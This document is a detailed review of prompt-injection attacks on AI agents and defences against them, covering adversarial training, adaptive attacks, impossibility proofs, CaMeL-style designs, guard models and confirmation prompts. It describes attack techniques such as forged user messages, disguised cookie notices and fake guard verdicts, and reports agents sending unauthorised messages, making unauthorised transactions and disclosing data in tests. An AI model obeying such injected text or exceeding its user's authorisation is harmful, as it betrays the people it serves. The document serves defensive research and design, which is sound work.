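OpenAI then used GPT-Red to produce attacks for training GPT-5.6. An earlier version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack that could work on GPT-5.1 at least 95% of the time. On GPT-5.6 Sol, it works less than 10% of the time. This is a large improvement, but it shows how hard it can be to eliminate even a known kind of attack. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that outsiders can't use it against other companies' agents.

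### Resistance to unfamiliar attackers

A model trained against one attacker may learn to resist that attacker's usual methods without learning to resist attacks in general. The best check is to test the model against an attacker that wasn't used in training.

OpenAI's most impressive figure doesn't pass this check. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. OpenAI measured this in new scenarios, but GPT-Red had also supplied attacks for Sol's training. The figure also excludes indirect injections, the kind web pages carry, which succeeded against Sol far more often in OpenAI's later tests.

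Gray Swan's attacks are a better test because they come from outside OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra also improved on Sol against them, but by much less than against OpenAI's own attacker. So the training seems to help against other attackers too, but the real gain is probably smaller than OpenAI measured internally.

The training may include very few attacks of some kinds. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited at those that use images. Chen and colleagues succeeded with attacks that used text in scanned documents, which suggests that images are a serious gap, although they tested models older than GPT-5.6.

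Earlier research gives good reason to test defences against new attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team chose a method to suit each defence, wrote attacks, scored the results and improved the best attacks. More than 500 people also competed to break defences. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

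Three of the 12 defences relied on training. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks. Adaptive attacks raised it to 96%, and they succeeded every time against the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Two defences that changed only the prompt did no better. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Adaptive attacks raised the success rates against them from as low as 1% to above 95%.

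Nasr and colleagues blame the use of fixed attacks in training. Research on image recognition had shown that such training fails against new attacks, and that resistance improves meaningfully only when the attacks are optimised during training. Even then, the resistance extends only to the kinds of attack used. GPT-Red's training does optimise attacks as it runs, so the study is not evidence that this training has failed. But the limit to the kinds of attack used applies to GPT-Red too, which is a reason to worry about images and long conversations.

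The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and feedback, so the 90% figure doesn't estimate what happens to ordinary users. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and they ask others to test in the same spirit:

- Attackers should know how the defence works and adapt to it, with enough computing power to search properly.
- Human attackers should take part. On a subset of the tests, people collectively succeeded every time and the automated search 69% of the time.
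- Developers should make a defence easy for outsiders to attack.
- Researchers shouldn't rely on a model alone to judge the results, because attacks can fool the judge as well.

A defence that survives all this still isn't proven safe. The testers have only failed to break it.

### Do more capable models resist better?

Dziemian and colleagues' competition showed at most a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Then, in mid-2026, resistance improved sharply from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test, and also in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6.

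These models were more capable than their predecessors, but OpenAI had also trained its models specifically to resist attacks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is more capable than its Sonnet 5, yet without safeguards it was far more vulnerable in the same browser test, which suggests that capability wasn't the main cause.

Size may help a model learn the hierarchy. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions. In Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system message. Across the eight models, however, some favoured the system, some favoured the user, and for others the source made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, and the researchers could tell from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. When they adjusted that activity, it followed the system's instruction 53% of the time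 instead of 13%. The conflicts concerned matters such as formatting, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks, but they suggest that a model can contain useful information about a conflict and still follow the wrong instruction.

Greater capability can also make an agent easier to misuse. An agent that can read small text in a picture or carry out a long series of steps can do the same for an attacker. Conversely, OpenAI acknowledges that a model can seem safer only because it does less. Better models also help attackers, and OpenAI expects its automated attacker to improve as its underlying models do.

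### The cost of ignoring documents

Documents are full of harmless instructions that users want followed, even when the text is untrusted. A hotel may ask guests who arrive late to email for a door code, and a user who has asked the agent to arrange a late arrival would expect it to send that email. Training an agent to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would be simplest, but it may serve users worse. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Willison drew attention to this point in OpenAI's original paper.

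A sentence's role can also depend on its context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is plain information in one context and an implied request to share project details in another. A filter that examined only the email couldn't tell the two cases apart.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested how well Meta SecAlign handles such differences. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. One email in each pair falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other made an ordinary request. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing. The original Llama model replied about half the time, and SecAlign, despite its security training, replied more than 85% of the time.

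In a second test, the user asked for a summary and a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 90% of the attacks and SecAlign only 55%. Perhaps SecAlign had learned to disregard suspicious text so thoroughly that it no longer reported it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training assumed a simpler situation, in which outside content should never lead to any action. A low attack success rate therefore isn't enough to judge a trained model by, although the failures of this one older model don't show that all such training harms judgement.

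Newer models resisted better when the user set clear limits. In another test, a colleague's email asked for two things, one that the user had authorised and one that involved writing to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Neither did so when the user had said that outside messages needed approval. The same instruction cut GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

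OpenAI has been moving away from detailed rules and towards relying on models' judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, it says it wants models to understand people's intentions in situations that their instructions don't cover. The new version keeps the chain of command and adds guidance on using context, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Better judgement should reduce needless refusals, but it may also help attackers, because an agent that infers its user's intentions can be misled about them.

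### Is complete resistance impossible?

OpenAI predicted in December 2025 that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Several papers in 2026 tried to prove that complete protection is impossible under certain conditions.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts trusted and untrusted words into numbers in the same way. They want a model's decisions about actions, such as whether to use a tool, to depend on what outside text means and never on how someone has encoded or phrased it. Their theorem has three assumptions:

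1. Untrusted text feeds into the calculation that decides on actions.
2. The model has no tamper-proof label for the source of each word, and must infer it from the same internal numbers it uses for everything else.
3. An attacker can express the same content in endless ways, and the model's resistance comes only from training on a finite number of them.

The second assumption limits how well a model can identify sources. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, even the best possible guess about where a given piece came from is wrong with probability

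½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the two kinds of text differ inside the model. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The error is zero only if they never overlap. They do overlap at the first step, because the model represents a word such as "you" with the same numbers whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume there is also some overlap at later steps, where the model has taken the context into account.

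They conclude that no training inside such a model can guarantee the property they want. This is right in that good behaviour on the phrasings a model has practised doesn't prove good behaviour on the rest. But the last step of the proof, from "not guaranteed" to "fails", doesn't follow, because a model might handle the other phrasings correctly without anyone being able to prove it. In their own small experiment, two models refused the harmful request under all five types of attack, although the attacks changed the wording of the models' answers.

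The property is also narrower than security. A model that obeyed every injected instruction, however the attacker phrased it, would satisfy it perfectly.

The theorem doesn't cover models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which an ordinary program decides which actions to allow. Lawrence doubts whether anyone could build a model that keeps instructions and data apart. The proof doesn't rule out such a model, but it doesn't show that one would work well either.

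Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument applies to any design. Suppose an email tells an assistant that the head of department has approved a refund. In one case the claim is true, and in another an attacker invented it, but everything the assistant can check is identical. The assistant must therefore pay with the same probability, p, in both cases. It wrongly pays the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

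This proof is sound, and it applies equally to a human clerk. More training wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in the email, but a call to the head of department would. The researchers say they haven't shown that such pairs of cases exist in every setting, though they expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision. The 50% applies to one matched pair and isn't an overall failure rate. If nearly all such emails are genuine, an assistant that always pays will rarely be wrong until attackers notice and send more fraudulent ones.

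Their experiment is less closely tied to the theorem than it may seem. An automated attacker revised emails until an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply that its user hadn't authorised. The revised emails succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised ones. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. But the assistant could have distinguished text inside an incoming email from a message sent directly by its user. OpenAI's 2025 rules give quoted text no authority, so better training could prevent at least some of these failures, although the assistant would then also ignore quoted approvals that are real.

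A third result, from *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), concerns wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. The paper proves that a wrapper can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. Prompts on the border between safe and unsafe lie arbitrarily close to safe ones, so the wrapper must leave some of them unchanged, and it can change their unsafe neighbours only slightly. The theorem doesn't apply to systems that reject some prompts instead of rewriting them, but such systems sometimes reject good ones.

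These results don't rule out guarantees for a whole system. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that one class of injections can't cause new leaks if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, it permanently loses the tools that those injections could misuse. For that class, the proof holds however the model behaves.

### Low enough for the task

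One reply to all the impossibility arguments is that users don't need a failure rate of zero. OpenAI says it aims to reduce the real risk over time by making attacks harder and more expensive. People already accept imperfect security when they use banks and email. The theorems don't establish how often a trained model will fail in practice, and the gains of 2026 show that training can greatly reduce the failure rate.

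Whether training can make a model resistant enough depends on the task. It may already have done so for some models, against at least some kinds of attack, on tasks where the worst outcome is booking a slightly worse hotel. An agent that could empty a savings account needs a failure rate thousands of times lower. Training might achieve that too, but no test of realistic size could confirm it.

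## Can the system around the model contain an attack that gets through?

Suppose training has failed and the booking agent follows an instruction that someone planted in a guest review. The damage now depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only reads public pages might recommend the wrong hotel, while one that can also open the user's inbox and send messages might forward the user's correspondence to a stranger. Designers can therefore assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit what a fooled agent can do. Browser makers already do this with decoders, which they run in sandboxes.

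### Three abilities that are dangerous together

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read text the attacker wrote, have access to private data, and have a way to send that data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum explains that a developer can prevent the theft by removing any one of the three.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

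- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers actions that send no data to the attacker, such as deleting files or making a booking.

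Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, deny it access to the real inbox, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's capabilities can also change partway through a task. It could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens a company's internal systems.

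The rule is hard to apply because even opening a web page counts as communication. A web address can carry data to whoever runs the site, so Meta's sample travel assistant opens only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it composed itself. Meta acknowledges that the rule also doesn't prevent every harm. An agent without property C can still give its user a false phone number for their bank.

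Most browser agents are useful because they have all three properties. To book a room, an agent has to read text written by hoteliers and guests, use the customer's account and make a reservation. Some developers offer a logged-out mode, which removes most of property B. A logged-out agent could compare rooms and leave the booking to the user. A second, logged-in session could make the booking, but it would still have to read the hotel's page, and any notes from the first session might contain the attacker's words.

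### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, lets an agent keep all three abilities but controls how untrusted text can affect them. Suppose the user asks the agent to find the hotel's address in its confirmation email and send that address to Ana.

1. A planning model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the latest email from the hotel, extracts the street address, looks up Ana in the user's contacts and sends her the address.
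2. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools. This model returns what it takes to be the address.
4. The interpreter records the source of each value. The street address came from the hotel's email, and Ana's email address came from the user's contacts.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy. A policy might let text from an outside email go to one of the user's contacts, but not to an email address that appeared in the same email.

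Suppose the hotel's email also contains an instruction to forward all the user's bookings to a stranger. The instruction may fool the second model, but that model can't send anything. The planner wrote the program before any model read the email, so the program has no line that forwards bookings.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control flow integrity. The planner alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Neither model has to recognise an attack for the guarantee to hold, so rewording the attack won't defeat the guarantee. A classifier, by contrast, only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

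CaMeL can't verify that the email is true. If an attacker forged it, Ana may receive the wrong address and go to the wrong building. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* makes this limit precise by comparing an agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan with the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The imaginary agent would also send Ana a false address if the email contained one, so a guarantee based on this comparison doesn't rule that out.

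The design also works poorly when the content determines what the agent should do. A user might ask the agent to handle whatever their hotel needs before they arrive. The planner can't list the necessary actions without reading the hotel's email, which it isn't allowed to do.

### When the agent works through a screen

CaMeL suits tools whose commands have a clear meaning. A command to send an email includes the recipient, so a policy can check the recipient. But a click at certain coordinates might open a menu or delete an account, depending on what is on the screen. The planner can't look at the screen to find out, because the screen may contain the attacker's text.

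Foerster and colleagues worked around this by having the planner prepare for many situations in advance. The program repeatedly uses a second model to describe the screen, compares the description with those situations, and takes the matching branch. The programs were much longer as a result, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on a standard test with text-based tools.

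The protected agent also completed fewer tasks. Of 109 computer tasks that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The 57% figure assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. The unprotected agent might also have failed some of the 109 tasks on a second try, so the comparison may overstate the loss. The protection nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed.

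An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes, a technique Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Their planner routinely included steps for dealing with cookie notices. When the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, the agent clicked on it and went to a site the attacker had chosen. Checking the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of the attack, and a second model that checked the first couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones.

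In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in the same system. They asked it to upvote a post on a forum page where they had planted misleading content. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted a different post. The program ran exactly as the planner wrote it, but the model that located the button returned the wrong coordinates. A guarantee about which commands run therefore gives much less protection to an agent that clicks than to one that sends emails through a dedicated tool.

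Their own system, Secure-CUA, plans one action at a time and protects the click as well. In their example, a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field:

1. Software covers the review and any advertisements with labelled placeholders.
2. A model that receives only the covered page writes a short program for the next action, which is to type the text of the review into the Description field.
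3. An isolated model reads the review and returns its text to the software, but not to the first model.
4. Another model finds the Description field on the covered page.
5. The software clicks there and inserts the text.

If the review contains an instruction to use the Title field instead, the software just copies that sentence into the description with the rest.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the system on 400 tasks across four websites, with three recent models. It completed 53.6% of the tasks, compared with 55.1% for an unprotected agent and 13.2% for Foerster and colleagues' system. Results varied by model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the protected agent outperformed the unprotected one on all four sites, perhaps because each model had less to keep track of. With Claude Opus 5, it trailed by as much as 13 percentage points on one site. The protected agent used about 10% more tokens and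 took roughly three times as long. The delay matters less for a booking that runs in the background than for one the user is watching.

None of these 400 tasks included an attack. The case for the system's security rests on a proof that assumes the software has labelled everything an attacker could control as untrusted. The researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand for each site, which nobody could do for the whole web. Prismata has a language model do the labelling, but *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Khodayari et al., 2026) cites experiments in which models labelled untrusted content unreliably. The paper's design hides the entire screen by default and uncovers only the parts that fixed rules identify as trusted, so a mistake is more likely to hide something useful than to reveal something dangerous.

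Khodayari and colleagues also argue that one yes-or-no answer drawn from hidden content can be enough to make an agent take a branch the attacker prefers. Secure-CUA limits this by fixing in advance what each answer may affect. But if the program checks whether guests found a hotel quiet and books it if they did, a few fake reviews can still determine whether it makes the booking.

Websites could make all this easier by offering agents a programming interface. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a proposal in which an agent works through such an interface and commits to a program before reading any untrusted content. A policy can check the meaning of a command to book a named hotel at a stated price, but not the meaning of a click. However, the agent could use only sites that offer such an interface.

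### What companies have deployed

Chrome's agent uses a looser arrangement, in which the model that plans its actions reads web pages and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action before the browser performs it. According to Parker, the critic receives a description of the proposed action but none of the page's unfiltered content, so an attacker can't use the page to give it instructions directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic blocks it and the planner tries something else. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

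Google Cloud describes the critic as partly inspired by CaMeL, but CaMeL hides the page from the planner, while Chrome hides it from the critic. Chrome's agent can therefore adapt to what it finds, which makes it more useful, but it lacks CaMeL's guarantee. The critic is also a model, and it might approve a harmful action that looks relevant to the task.

Chrome also restricts which sites the agent can use. Parker describes two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate check that isn't exposed to web content decides whether a site belongs on either list. The model doesn't receive material that a page embeds from an unlisted site. An agent booking a room might be able to read a travel blog and act on the booking site, but have no access to the user's bank. Chrome also stops the agent from opening addresses the model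 has made up unless those addresses are already publicly known.

Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could act. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome's agent could still read another site's page inside an iframe. Even the full design wouldn't stop cross-site prompting, which can happen entirely on one permitted site.

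Anthropic puts its main safeguards before and after the model. It uses software called probes to inspect whatever a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In auto mode, a classifier also checks the action the model is about to take and blocks it if it seems dangerous. Anthropic's agent product Claude Cowork runs the probes whether or not auto mode is on.

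Companies that run agents on their own systems can limit what the agents can do inside those systems. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. For example, an expenses agent might be allowed to file claims in its employer's finance system but not to approve them. This limit would hold even if an attacker completely controlled the model.

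### Guard models

The probes and Chrome's page classifier are both detectors. Many detectors are guard models, separate models that inspect what an agent reads. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one that examines both a page's HTML and a screenshot, so it can catch instructions that appear in only one of them. They trained it on about 177,000 examples from 719 websites and platforms. Roughly half contained attacks, and many of the rest contained harmless text in the same places.

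WARD caught more than 99% of attacks in the researchers' own test and 100% of those in four outside collections. In 7,605 steps of ordinary browsing by an agent running GPT-4o, the larger version of WARD raised about 19 false alarms (0.25%), and the agent completed about two fewer of its 802 tasks as a result. WARD runs alongside the agent and finishes first, so it adds no delay.

The false alarm rate may be higher on other websites. Wang and colleagues tested WARD and another detector on their own set of websites and found much higher rates, the lowest being 6%. If a booking takes 20 pages and errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.25% would interrupt about 5% of bookings, while a rate of 6% would interrupt about 71%.

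A guard model also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can write instructions for the guard as well as for the agent. When Cao and colleagues added a fake verdict to a page's HTML saying the page was harmless, the recall of an earlier guard, WebAgentGuard-8b, fell from 85% to 23%. WARD caught every such attack, but only because the researchers had trained it on 10,500 examples of them. Without that training, recall for the larger version of WARD fell as low as 17% on one of the outside collections.

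Cao and colleagues also tested WARD against an automated attacker that revised its attempts after each failure. With up to ten attempts, the attacker got past WARD in 3% to 6% of cases. But they had trained WARD against the same kind of attacker, with five attempts, so a test from another research group, based on text tasks such as summarising documents, is better evidence. In that test, attacks succeeded in about 3% of cases against WARD and 92% against two older defences. These are good results, but attackers who spent weeks studying WARD might do better, as Nasr and colleagues did against other defences that had looked nearly perfect.

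### When a second layer helps

Suppose that one safeguard misses 10% of attacks and another also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both and the second safeguard adds nothing. In general, the share that gets through is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor is often larger than the safeguard's overall miss rate, because the attacks that reach it have already fooled something else.

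A weak layer of safeguards may add little protection. Anthropic published results from a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which attacks on the model alone succeeded 8.0% of the time. The original safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%, stopping about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The same safeguard can also help one model much more than another. In Anthropic's July 2026 coding test, turning on the probes cut successful attempts by about 70% for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but by only 9% for Mythos 5. This suggests that the probes also missed most of the attacks that fooled Mythos 5, though the numbers of successes were small. For that model, multiplying the two layers' separate miss rates would have underestimated how often attacks got past both.

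In auto mode, probes check incoming content and a classifier checks outgoing actions. An attack has to get past both, and because they check different things, they should share fewer mistakes. Anthropic says they therefore "fail independently", but checking different things doesn't make their mistakes statistically independent. For the browser test, Anthropic published results with no safeguards and with both layers, but not with each layer separately, so outsiders can't calculate how much the mistakes overlap.

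Several layers of defense are likely to miss the same fraud. A filter, probe or guard model may not flag a fake hotel page. There is no obvious reason for Chrome's critic to block the payment, and a CaMeL-style plan might already include it. A useful extra layer would have to check something else, such as who owns the site or whether the payment is refundable.

### Asking the user first

A confirmation step lets a person catch attacks that the other layers miss. Chrome's agent has to ask the user before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, and before it signs in with a saved password. The browser checks for sensitive sites against a list, so the model can't skip the confirmation for those sites. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to" pause and either get permission or have the user complete the step.

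OpenAI measured how often its own models caused an unintended outcome with and without a confirmation policy. The tasks used realistic workplace software and involved ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. The table shows the results.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol: without / with | GPT-6 Astra: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% / 8.0% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
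| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% / 7.4% | 6.8% / 4.3% |
| Private data disclosed | 14.1% / 8.8% | 4.3% / 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% / 8.4% | 1.7% / 1.4% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but barely changed Astra's. Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it, so most of the improvement from Sol to Astra came from the model itself. The policy still prevented about a third of Astra's unauthorised transactions. It had no measurable effect on data disclosure, perhaps because a model asks for approval only when it recognises that an action needs it.

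These figures measure mistakes on confusing tasks with no outside attacker, so they are weak evidence of how the policy would perform during an attack. OpenAI gives the policy to the model as instructions, so an attacker who has taken control of the model might also get it to skip asking for confirmation. A confirmation that the browser or the interpreter enforces doesn't have this weakness.

Confirmation prompts depend on the person answering them. Meta lists users blindly confirming a warning as one way a design that follows the Rule of Two can still fail. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through may create only "the illusion of oversight". Neither gives a figure for how often this happens. In Tang and colleagues' study, supervision roughly halved the number of dark patterns that caught people, but the participants were watching a recording for a researcher and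 were probably more attentive than someone approving a tenth request while doing something else.

This weakens the Rule of Two for the agents that need it most. An agent with all three properties depends on the user's approval, and if the user reads only one request in five, approval will stop at most a fifth of the attacks that reach that stage. Asking less often should help, because people tire of frequent requests. For example, an agent could make refundable bookings under a set price without asking, and ask only before payments the user can't reverse.

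If the agent writes the request, the request may repeat whatever the attacker told the agent, such as a real hotel's name on a payment to a fake one. The browser can show the site's actual address and the exact amount without involving the model, which a careful user can check.
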